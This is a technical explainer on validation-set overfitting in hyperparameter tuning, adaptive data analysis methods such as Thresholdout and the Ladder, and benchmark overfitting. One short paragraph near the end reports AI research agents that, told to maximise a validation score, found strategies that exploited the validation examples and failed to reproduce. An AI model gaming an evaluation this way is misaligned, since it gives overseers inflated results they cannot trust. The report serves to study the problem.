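Random search chooses its configurations without looking at earlier scores, so its validation gap comes only from keeping the best of many noisy scores. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it can also move towards configurations that suit the particular validation examples. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn separated these two effects by running both methods on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, with 250 configurations per search and 100 repetitions per dataset. Each search chose the learning algorithm and the data preparation as well as the hyperparameters. For datasets with more than 3,000 examples, they used 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing. They split smaller datasets into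 40 percent training, 20 percent validation and 40 percent test data.

The configurations that Bayesian optimisation chose had an average accuracy gap of 3.3 percentage points on the 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 points on the 19 datasets with more classes. The median gap was 2.3 points in both groups, so a few datasets with large gaps pulled the averages up.

To isolate the effect of adapting to earlier scores, the researchers measured the gap of the configuration proposed at each trial, whether or not it won, and averaged each trial's gap over the 100 repetitions. For random search this average should stay near zero, because no proposal depends on the validation set. For Bayesian optimisation on an income-prediction dataset, it rose steadily to about 0.8 points by the end. The final chosen configuration on that dataset had a gap of 2.2 points, which suggests that picking the top score contributed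 more to the gap than the adaptive proposals did. The rise was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but only 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

As the validation set grew, the gap shrank faster for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. With 100 validation examples, the gap after Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as after random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times as large. But Bayesian optimisation still found better models. Schneider and colleagues also found that two Bayesian methods had slightly higher odds of overtuning than random search, but that when overtuning occurred, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of the two methods had clearly lower test regret.

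In the bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) measured the same quantities while adapting four small pre-trained language models to new tasks, with 30 trials per search. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 1,257 validation examples, the gap averaged just under 0.9 points and overtuning averaged 0.28 points. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with 8,980 validation examples, the figures were 0.2 and 0.04 points. Bayesian optimisation overtuned more than random search, contrary to Schneider and colleagues' finding about the size of overtuning. Agbaria tentatively attributes the disagreement to the very different experimental set-ups. It remains unresolved, because the differences between the methods are small and the data did not meet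 the assumptions of the thesis's significance tests.

### Reducing the noise in the validation score

The most reliable remedy is to make the validation score less noisy. In 5-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into five parts, trains the model five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. With 500 examples, a single 20 percent holdout split scores each configuration on 100 examples, while cross-validation scores it on all 500. Repeating the process with new random divisions makes the score depend less on how the examples were divided. Cross-validation requires 5 training runs for each configuration, or 25 with five repetitions.

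Cross-validation doesn't eliminate the problem. Schröder and colleagues found that 10-fold cross-validation cut the gap after Bayesian optimisation from 2.2 to 1.3 points on the income dataset. Across the four datasets where they tried cross-validation, the gap averaged 1.8 points, and the optimiser's proposals still became increasingly fitted to the validation data on all four.

Stopping a search early can reduce overtuning. Anastasiia Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping Bayesian optimisation once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the best configuration's validation score. When Schneider and colleagues tested this rule with 5-fold cross-validation, the odds of overtuning fell by about 40 percent and its relative size by about a quarter. They consider the benefit modest, partly because cross-validation had already removed much of the overtuning. A search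 that stops early may miss a better configuration that a longer search would have found. The rule also depends on the variance of a cross-validation score, which cannot be estimated without bias.

Another approach is to use the validation set to guide the search and a separate selection set to choose the winning configuration. In a 2018 study of 118 datasets, Julien-Charles Lévesque found that this made the final models worse on new data because it left less data for the search. With either early stopping or a selection set, the winning score is still not safe to report as an estimate of performance on new data, because it helped decide the outcome.

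### Why reshuffling can widen the gap and improve the choice

Most searches use the same split of the data for every configuration, because this seems the fairest comparison. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that drawing a new random split for each configuration often led to better models, especially with a single holdout split.

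Suppose a search tries ten similar configurations with a true error of 20 percent and ten others, also similar to each other, with a true error of 22 percent. The typical noise in a validation error is 3 points. With a fixed split, similar configurations make nearly the same mistakes on the validation examples, so the noise is nearly the same for all ten in a group. The search selects from the worse group whenever that group's noise is more than 2 points lower than the other's, which happens about 32 percent of the time. On average, the selected configuration has a true error of 20.6 percent and a validation error of 19.1 percent, a gap of 1.5 points.

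If each configuration instead gets its own split, and we treat the noise as independent, each group gets ten chances at a lucky score. The better group starts 2 points ahead, and the worse group now wins only about 20 percent of the time, so the winner's true error falls to about 20.4 percent. But the winning score is now the best of twenty separate draws instead of two. It averages about 15 percent, and the gap between it and the true error grows to more than 5 points.

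Schneider and colleagues found the same combination in the searches that used a holdout split and selected by ranking quality. Reshuffling widened the gap by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, but it reduced test regret by about 0.6 points and the odds of overtuning by nearly a quarter.

Nagler and colleagues derived how each scheme changes the noise when the data set is large. The table below assumes validation sets that hold 20 percent of the data and shows noise variance relative to that of 5-fold cross-validation. The last column shows the factor by which reshuffling multiplies the correlation between the noise in two configurations' scores, so 1 means no change.

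| Scheme | Noise variance | Correlation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, fixed | 5 | 1 |
| Holdout, reshuffled | 5 | 0.2 |
| Five random holdout splits, fixed | 1.8 | 1 |
| Five random holdout splits, reshuffled | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, fixed or reshuffled | 1 | 1 |

Reshuffling barely helps cross-validation because every example serves as validation data exactly once, however the data are split. With holdout, reshuffling leaves each score just as noisy but stops neighbouring configurations from sharing that noise, which helps when it keeps a whole region of bad configurations from looking good by chance.

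Reshuffling can also hurt when the noise shifts all scores up or down together, because a fixed split then ranks the configurations almost perfectly and reshuffling spoils the ranking. If one configuration is clearly the best, there is little overtuning to prevent. In simulations with a known error curve, Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling helped when the curve was flat near its minimum and the noise was not too strongly correlated. On real data, reshuffled holdout was often about as good as 5-fold cross-validation and needed a fifth of the training runs. For log loss on small samples, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning on average across all schemes and measures.

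### Compared with per-weight tuning

When Cherian and colleagues used one strength per weight, the gap between validation and test accuracy was at least 34 points, compared with the 1 to 5 points typical of ordinary tuning. Larger validation sets don't fully explain the smaller gaps, since many of the ordinary searches also had only 100 validation examples.

A learning rate or a shared decay strength affects every weight at once, so tuning it can hardly fit individual validation labels. Random search and Bayesian optimisation also get only one validation score from each training run, whereas the hypergradient gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to each weight's decay strength.

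Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned on the test set to measure how much a few global settings can fit it. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five datasets. Each search drew 30 random configurations, which included the random seed for the starting weights. They then compared the test scores of the configuration that did best on validation data and the one that did best on the test set.

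Choosing the configuration by its test-set accuracy raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset for detecting paraphrases in sentence pairs. In 48 percent of the CIFAR-10 searches this produced no gain, almost always because the same configuration ranked first on both the validation and test sets. When the weights were trained directly on the test images as a check, every architecture reached 100 percent accuracy. Per-weight tuning is much closer to that check than to the search over 30 configurations.

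These results apply to short random searches. The researchers note that search methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gains, and that their experiment doesn't cover many groups tuning on the same test set over several years.

### Reporting a score after tuning

Even a small inflation can matter when a developer reports a score. On MRPC, some neighbouring models in Fregonara and colleagues' ranking were only 0.3 points apart, and tuning on the test set inflated scores by at least three times that much. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers tuned every model the same way. But a developer who tuned one model on the test set and compared it with a rival tuned on validation data would give the first an unfair advantage.

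The gap also varies too much to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. It depends on the data, the model, the number of trials and the search method, and reshuffling the splits can improve the choice of hyperparameters while making the best validation score much less accurate. Developers therefore need to measure performance on examples that were not used in the search. They can use a single test set or, when data are scarce, nested resampling. Schneider and colleagues credit Cawley and Talbot with establishing that nested resampling is essential for an unbiased estimate.

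In nested resampling with five outer parts, the developer sets one part aside, runs the whole search on the other four, retrains the best configuration on those four, and scores it on the part set aside. The search can use cross-validation within the four parts. The developer repeats this for each outer part and averages the five scores. Each example is used for testing once, on a model that was trained and tuned without it.

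With 500 examples and a model that is right 80 percent of the time, accuracy measured on a 100-example test set has a typical error of 4 points. Nested resampling scores all 500 examples, which reduces the error to roughly 2 points, though the true error is somewhat uncertain because the five models share training data. It also requires five complete searches. With 500 configurations and 5-fold cross-validation inside each search, that means 12,500 training runs instead of 2,500, plus five to retrain the winners.

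The five searches may choose different configurations, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and training works on a data set of about this size, rather than how well any one model works. The estimate is usually slightly pessimistic because each search had only 80 percent of the data. The developer can then run the procedure once more on all the examples to produce the final model. If the developer tries several procedures and reports the best outer score, that score has become a validation score and is biased for the same reason as before.

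## Repeated use of one holdout set

A holdout set is any data that developers keep out of training to score models. Theorists call choosing what to try next based on earlier scores on the same set adaptive data analysis. They have worked out roughly how many scores one holdout set can provide before the scores stop predicting performance on new data, and how to increase that number. An analyst can overfit a holdout set using only the scores, without seeing its labels.

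### Overfitting by majority vote

Suppose a holdout set has 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and a coin flip decided every label. No classifier can have a true accuracy other than 50 percent. An analyst may submit lists of predictions and learns only the accuracy of each list. The analyst then does the following:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random predictions and record the scores.
2. Invert every list that scored below 50 percent, so that each yes becomes a no. A list that scored 49.6 percent now scores 50.4.
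3. For each example, let the 1,000 lists vote, and submit the majority answers as a new list.

A random list's score typically differs from 50 percent by about half a point. After the inversions the average score is 50.4 percent, so each vote on a given example has a probability of about 0.504 of being right. Out of 1,000 votes, about 504 are correct, give or take 16. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are correct, which happens about 60 percent of the time, so the final list scores about 60 percent on the holdout set. Its true accuracy is 50 percent because the votes on new examples are still coin flips.

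If the analyst had kept the best of the 1,000 lists, its score would have been about 51.6 percent. The table shows both strategies for other numbers of submissions.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

With k lists and n examples, the vote gains roughly √(k/n)/π as long as k is well below n. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call a version of this procedure the boosting attack and prove that its gain is of order √(k/n). They also ran it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for a public score, much as the competition site Kaggle does. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

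Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this does not stop the attack, which still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

### Why combining scores costs more than choosing one

Identifying the best of 1,000 lists takes about 10 bits of information about the labels. The majority vote uses 1,000 bits, one for whether each list scored above or below 50 percent. With 10,000 examples, the bound for a fixed list of configurations is 1.9 points for 1,000 candidates. The majority vote is one of 2^1000 possible final lists, and the same bound for that many candidates is 18.6 points. The actual gains were 1.6 points for the best list and 10 points for the vote, both within these bounds.

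The information matters because each list has a tiny accidental edge on these particular labels, and these edges add up. When k lists vote, their combined edge grows in proportion to k, while the random disagreement between them grows only with √k. Picking the best list uses only one of the 1,000 edges.

An exact accuracy score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so it carries up to 13.3 bits, and by this count as few as 753 scores might determine every label. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that on the order of n/log n scores are enough for n examples, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. This requires the analyst to control the prediction for each example, which is easy in competitions that publish the inputs and hide only the labels.

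Having more possible labels makes the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues proved that with m labels, and k not too large, an analyst who starts without knowledge of the labels can gain at most about √(k/(nm)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same gain therefore takes at least m/2 times as many submissions as in a yes-or-no problem. They also attacked ImageNet, an image collection whose test set has 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels. Their best attack started from a trained model with about 75 percent accuracy and gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. With random yes-or-no labels, voting would gain 10 points with the same number of images and submissions. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would carry out such an attack by accident.

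### How many questions a holdout set can answer

The theory covers statistical queries, a general kind of question that includes asking for a model's accuracy. A query assigns every possible example a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer is the average value over the distribution the data come from. For accuracy, the query assigns 1 to examples the model gets right and 0 to the others. The holdout set is a sample of n examples from that distribution. An answer counts as accurate if it is within some tolerance of the right answer.

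If the analyst writes down all k queries beforehand, the plain average over the holdout set works very well. The chance that any of the k answers is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples, an analyst can ask a million queries chosen in advance and have at most about a 3 percent chance that any answer is off by more than 3 points. In the voting example, the answer to the 1,001st query was off by 10 points because that query depended on the earlier answers.

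The safe textbook solution is to use fresh examples for every query, but the amount of data then grows in proportion to the number of queries, k. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that adding random noise to each answer lets n examples support about n² adaptive queries. A slower method supports a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples, which has 237 digits for images of 784 black or white pixels.

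Dwork and colleagues also showed that the number of rounds of adaptivity can matter more than the number of queries. A new round begins each time the analyst uses earlier answers to choose what to ask next. With r rounds and tolerance τ, the data required grow as

r × ln k / τ²

The voting attack has only one such change of plan, since the analyst can write all 1,000 random lists in advance and only the vote depends on their scores. Scoring the random lists on one holdout set and the vote on another would therefore defeat it. A developer who tunes by hand may change plans after nearly every score, which would make r close to k. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends adding normally distributed noise for analyses with many rounds, and splitting the data or using a reusable holdout for those with few.

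### Why random noise helps

The proof of the n² result uses differential privacy, a concept researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if replacing any one example changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, the output reveals very little about any single example.

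Suppose an analyst sees the holdout set only through such a procedure and then chooses a query. The analyst would have been almost as likely to choose that query if one particular example had not been in the set. By the same argument as for a stable search, the query's average value on examples in the set is therefore at most e^ε times its average value on new examples. On average, the holdout answer exceeds the right answer by at most e^ε − 1, about 5 percentage points for ε = 0.05. Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger version, that a large gap is unlikely in any single draw of the data, which matters when the analyst asks many queries.

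Differential privacy has two properties that ordinary stability lacks. Its guarantee holds no matter what the analyst does with the answers, and its parameters combine predictably when the analyst asks more queries.

With n = 10,000 examples, replacing one moves an average by at most 0.0001. If the program adds Laplace noise (random numbers that are mostly small, with typical size set by a scale σ) with σ = 0.01, each answer has ε = 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. In the worst case, the ε values of k answers add up to 0.01 × k. Under a slightly looser definition, they partly cancel and the total grows roughly as 0.01 × √k. Doubling n halves the ε of each answer, so under the looser definition the analyst can ask four times as many queries for the same total, which is why the number of queries grows as n².

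Adding noise to the scores slows overfitting but does not prevent it. In the voting example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points on every score cuts the vote's gain from 10 points to about 2.4. With about 17,000 lists instead of 1,000, the analyst could still gain 10 points.

### Limits on any method

Efficient methods might answer more than n² adaptive queries, but Hardt and Ullman showed in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that none can answer much more than n³. Their proof describes an analyst who works out which examples are in the hidden sample.

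The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, which companies can also use to trace pirated films by giving each customer a copy with different watermarks. Each possible example gets its own pattern of yes and no values over a long list of queries. If a program answers from its sample, its answers must follow the patterns of the examples in that sample, so the analyst can identify at least one of them. Encryption hides the values for examples outside the sample, so the program cannot use them to disguise its answers. After about n² queries, the analyst has identified one example, removes it from later queries and starts again. Once almost all the examples are known, the analyst can easily write a query that the program answers very inaccurately.

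Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, designed a code that identifies every example in the sample using one sequence of about n² queries. This lowered the limit to roughly the number of queries that adding noise can handle. This limit and the earlier, higher one both rely on a standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also proved a version that holds even for a program with unlimited computing power, as long as each example has about n² yes-or-no attributes. The limits don't apply when there are few possible examples compared with n, because the sample then describes the whole source accurately.

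Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that the noise doesn't have to be random if the analyst has limited computing power, because a program can extract a few random bits from the sample itself and stretch them into numbers that look random. Against an analyst with unlimited computing power, any method without random numbers fails after about n log n queries. Such an analyst can list every possible sample and calculate what the program would answer for each one, then look for a query where any acceptable answer rules out about half of the remaining samples, and repeat this until one is left. Cohen and colleagues first proved this limit only for special cases, and obtained the general proof with ChatGPT.

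The table summarises the results for a fixed tolerance, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| How the queries arrive | How the program answers | Queries that n examples support |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Plain average | Exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive | Plain average | About n |
| Adaptive | Average plus random noise | About n² |
| Adaptive | Any efficient method | No more than about n² |
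| Adaptive, analyst with unlimited computing power | Any method without random numbers | No more than about n |

The upper limits describe the worst case, in which an analyst knows the source of the data and tries to break the system. They don't predict how much an ordinary research group will overfit.

### Thresholdout

Most developers don't need the holdout set to answer every query. They have a training set, and mainly want to know whether a result on it holds up elsewhere. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst can do anything with the training set but reaches the holdout set only through the program. Its settings are a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and it works like this:

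1. Draw Laplace noise γ with scale 2σ, and use T + γ as the working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise draw new noise η with scale 4σ, and compute the average of the query on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. If the two averages differ by more than T + γ + η, return the holdout average plus new noise with scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new γ.
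5. If they don't, return the training average.

Suppose T is 4 points and a model scores 80 percent on the training set. If it scores 79 percent on the holdout set, Thresholdout will almost certainly return 80 percent. The analyst could have calculated the training score directly, so they learn only that the holdout score is close to it. If the holdout score is 70 percent, Thresholdout returns approximately 70 percent and uses one unit of the budget.

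Adding noise to the threshold also makes it harder to infer the holdout score. If the threshold were exact, an analyst could submit slightly altered models until the answer switched from the training average to the holdout average, and work out the holdout score from the point where it switched.

Because agreement between the training and holdout estimates uses almost none of the budget, the total number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit the training set. The theorem's constants, however, are very large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5 percent chance of failure and a budget of one overfitted query, the formula requires about 7 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, and they chose less cautious settings in their experiment.

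The experiment resembles Freedman's paradox. The researchers generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 attributes each. The attributes were random numbers unrelated to the labels, which were coin flips. An analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a magnitude of at least 1/√n, or 0.01, on both sets. About 5 percent of the attributes, or about 500, pass this check by luck. Of these, the analyst took the k attributes with the strongest training correlations and combined them in a simple linear classifier.

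With k = 500, the classifier scored over 63 percent on both the training set and the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. The attributes that passed had an average holdout correlation of only about 0.015, but combining 500 of these accidental correlations is enough to reach 63 percent, just as a majority vote can combine many weak predictors into a stronger one. When the analyst checked the attributes through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In a second version, 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

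These results come from artificial data and a single strategy, so they show that Thresholdout can work with far fewer than 7 million examples but not that it usually will.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, point out that the budget runs out quickly if many of the analyst's ideas overfit the training set. Their alternative returns only whether a hypothesis passes a test on the holdout set, and the analyst stops after a few have passed. Every answer before the first pass is the same, so the analyst could have written down the same list of hypotheses without the holdout set. The list therefore counts as fixed in advance and can be exponentially long. However, the analyst never learns how close a failed hypothesis came to passing.

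### The Ladder

Competition organisers can't use Thresholdout in its usual form, because they receive lists of predictions and don't know how well each model did on the participants' training data. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this case. Its only goal is an accurate figure for the best submission so far, and it doesn't try to estimate the rest. For a step size η, it treats each submission as follows:

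1. Compute the submission's error on the holdout set.
2. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

In the voting attack, 1,000 random lists produce only seven or eight new records on average, even if any improvement counts as a record. The analyst learns only that the other lists did not beat the record. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack so that only record-breaking lists voted, and the published score was still no further from the true score than one would expect from the luckiest of k random lists.

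The worst-case proof counts the histories that the leaderboard could produce. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, and a history is fully described by when each one occurred and what the new value was. With η = 0.05, a history takes at most about 360 bits for 1,000 submissions and 580 for a million. With 10,000 examples, applying the fixed-list bound to every classifier that could appear in any history gives a maximum error of about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 for a million.

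The Ladder's guarantee that the error is at most 16 points is weak, given that voting gains only 10 points from 1,000 submissions on an ordinary leaderboard. But this limit hardly grows with more submissions, whereas a vote over a million random lists of labels would get practically every holdout label right on an ordinary leaderboard. With the best step size, the Ladder's maximum error scales as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No leaderboard can do better than √(log k/n), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. The Ladder uses no random numbers, but its guarantee doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues' result because the Ladder leaves most queries unanswered.

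Choosing η beforehand is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets the margin automatically. A new submission has to beat the previous best by at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' losses on individual examples. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder barely changes the rankings when they are already reliable. The voting attack shows that it can protect a leaderboard from overfitting.

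The Ladder has a weakness when one participant holds several accounts and each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples then has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

A developer who checks only whether each new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. Blum and Hardt give this as one explanation for why reusing a holdout set often causes less overfitting than the worst case allows. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI coding agents that improve themselves by changing a stored collection of skills. An update takes effect only if it passes a check on a fixed validation set. Rejected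 updates change nothing, so the agent can reach only a finite number of collections. This makes it possible to calculate how large the validation set must be for a given maximum number of accepted updates.

### From scores to hypergradients

Gradient-based tuning also fits the definition of adaptive analysis. *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (2022) treats gradient descent as an analyst that repeatedly queries the gradient at its current position and then moves. Tuning with hypergradients follows the same pattern. The validation loss is an average over the validation examples, and H and M in the formula depend only on the training data, so the slope for each hyperparameter is an average of values that are each computed from one validation example. Once those values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their average is a statistical query.

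A search that uses only scores makes one query per training run, whereas a gradient search makes one query per hyperparameter at every step. For AlexNet with 50 million decay strengths, a single hypergradient amounts to 50 million queries to a set of 50 images, for which the n² limit is 2,500. The MNIST classifier, with 7,840 strengths and 6,000 validation images, would reach its n² limit of 36 million after about 4,600 steps. These comparisons are rough because the theory leaves out constants and many of the hypergradient's components carry overlapping information.

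Counting the information in the labels leads to the same conclusion. Accuracy on 50 images can take 51 values, so each score gives at most 5.7 bits, and an analyst needs at least 30 scores to learn the 166 bits in the labels of a ten-class problem. A hypergradient is computed directly from the labels. One hypergradient would give 50 million equations for 50 unknown labels, so someone who knew the images and the model could in general work out all the labels from it.

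Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example. The data are n examples with d attributes, all random noise with a true average of zero. An analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, and combines the d signs into one linear model whose weight vector has length 1. The model's average output is about 0.8 × √(d/n) on the sample, while the true average is zero for every such model. The d sample averages are the gradient of the average output, which the analyst wants to maximise, so a gradient search would get them all in one step.

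For this reason, Cherian and colleagues describe large-scale tuning as adaptive data analysis. They reject limited or noisy access to the validation set as a remedy, warning that in real problems it can "catastrophically and unnecessarily limit the model's performance". They propose their penalty on disagreeing gradients instead.

A rough calculation supports them for very small validation sets. Suppose the slopes computed from any one example form a vector of length 1 at most. Replacing one of 50 examples can then change the average by up to 0.04. To hide such a change, each slope needs noise of about that size. Across 50 million slopes, the noise vector would be about 280 times as long as the largest possible hypergradient, so the search would be following noise. With 7,840 slopes and 6,000 examples, the noise for one step has a length of only about 0.03. Protecting 1,000 steps takes about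 30 times more noise per step, making the noise about as long as the largest possible hypergradient. Noisy hypergradients could therefore be practical for moderate numbers of hyperparameters and large validation sets, but not for the experiments with 50 images.

Thresholdout is also hard to apply when hyperparameters are tuned with hypergradients. It uses up its budget when training and holdout scores disagree, and a network with per-weight regularization strengths can label every training image correctly and still do badly on new images. Almost every query would then use some of the budget, which would soon run out. The Ladder doesn't release gradients, so it can't guide a gradient search, but it could help decide when to stop one. A developer could compute hypergradients on one part of the held-out data and use a Ladder on another part to check whether the current model is clearly better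 than the best so far. Each check uses one query, however many hyperparameters there are.

The worst-case theory may also describe gradient tuning better than it describes human researchers. Researchers usually have reasons for trying an idea besides its effect on validation loss, and they would discard many ideas that make no sense. A gradient search accepts any change that lowers the validation loss, including changes that help only because of noise in the validation examples.

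The same issue of how much detail to reveal arises with AI agents that do research. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score aggressively found strategies that failed when researchers tried to reproduce them without the validation set. According to *RoboPhD* (2026), GEPA and Autoresearch, two automatic methods for improving AI agents, take the usual precaution of returning only the average validation score, not the results on individual problems.

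A larger validation set uses up evaluations that give the search very little information. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, GEPA could try about 7 candidates with a validation set of 200 examples and about 13 with 100 examples. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons, even though it is easier to overfit.

*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes automated research in which hypotheses, code and data can all change in response to the same validation signal. The search has unrestricted access to the validation data, but when it ends, the researchers freeze the selected models and score them once on held-out data.

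## Public benchmarks and how much they have been overfitted

A public benchmark is a holdout set that thousands of researchers use to compare their models, reading each other's results and building on whatever scored well. In 2019, researchers checked two image benchmarks and more than a hundred competitions and found little overfitting from this repeated use, although by the worst-case theory popular benchmarks should have become useless within a few years. Language models have since raised two other concerns: test questions can end up in the training data, and companies can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

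### Four reasons a benchmark score can be too high

Suppose a model gets 90 percent on a benchmark and 82 percent on newly written questions. Apart from sampling noise, the gap can have four causes, and each requires a different test.

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reuse | Researchers design new models in the light of earlier scores on the same items | Score the models on hidden items from a random split of the same pool. The most heavily tuned models should lose the most. |
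| Contamination | The training data contain the test items or close copies | Reword the items, or write equivalent new ones. Only models that saw the originals should lose much. |
| Selective reporting | A developer tests several variants and publishes only the best score | Score the published variant again on fresh items and compare it with all the unpublished ones. The loss should be about what luck among that many variants would produce. |
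| Different data | The new items are harder or come from another source | Score models that are older than the benchmark. They should lose accuracy too. |

The tests work best in combination. Suppose an older model, finished before the benchmark came out, gets 60 percent on the old questions and 55 percent on the new ones. It could not have memorised or adapted to the old questions, so the new ones are probably harder, which may account for about 5 of the newer model's 8 lost points. This estimate is rough, because a harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount. Testing the newer model on reworded versions of the old questions would then show how much of the remaining 3 points comes from memorised items.

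### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had competed on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and they commonly tuned hyperparameters directly on them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from Flickr photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They also copied the original labelling instructions, then scored a wide range of published models, none newer than early 2019, on the old and new images.

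| Model | Benchmark | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features, an older method | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best network tested | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| 152-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
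| Fisher vectors, an older method | ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model did worse on the new images. To find out why, the researchers split the difference in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The drop in accuracy from the old test set to a new one has three parts. The adaptivity gap is how much the old test error understates the true error because people tuned on those images. The distribution gap is the effect of a change in the kind of data. The third part is sampling noise in the new test set, which with 10,000 images is about 1 point at most at 95 percent confidence, far too little to explain drops of 11 points.

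Nobody can separate the first two parts for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If adaptation to the old images had caused the drops, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they came after more years of tuning. Instead, they lost less. The models kept almost the same ranking, and each percentage point gained on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

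A simple model from the same paper shows how harder images alone could produce this pattern. Give each classifier a skill s, and each image a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

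Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

With σ = 1, classifiers with skills 1 and 2 get 76 and 92 percent on an old test set with μ = 0, and 64 and 86 percent on a new one with μ = 0.5. Even without any overfitting, the better classifier loses between 6 and 7 points and the weaker one loses 12, so the difference between them grows from 16 points to 22.

The example also limits what we can conclude from the slopes. If harder images push the slope above 1, a small amount of adaptive overfitting could lower it slightly without anyone noticing. Recht and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their evidence. They note that if every model lost about the same number of points because of tuning on the test set, the ranking would look the same.

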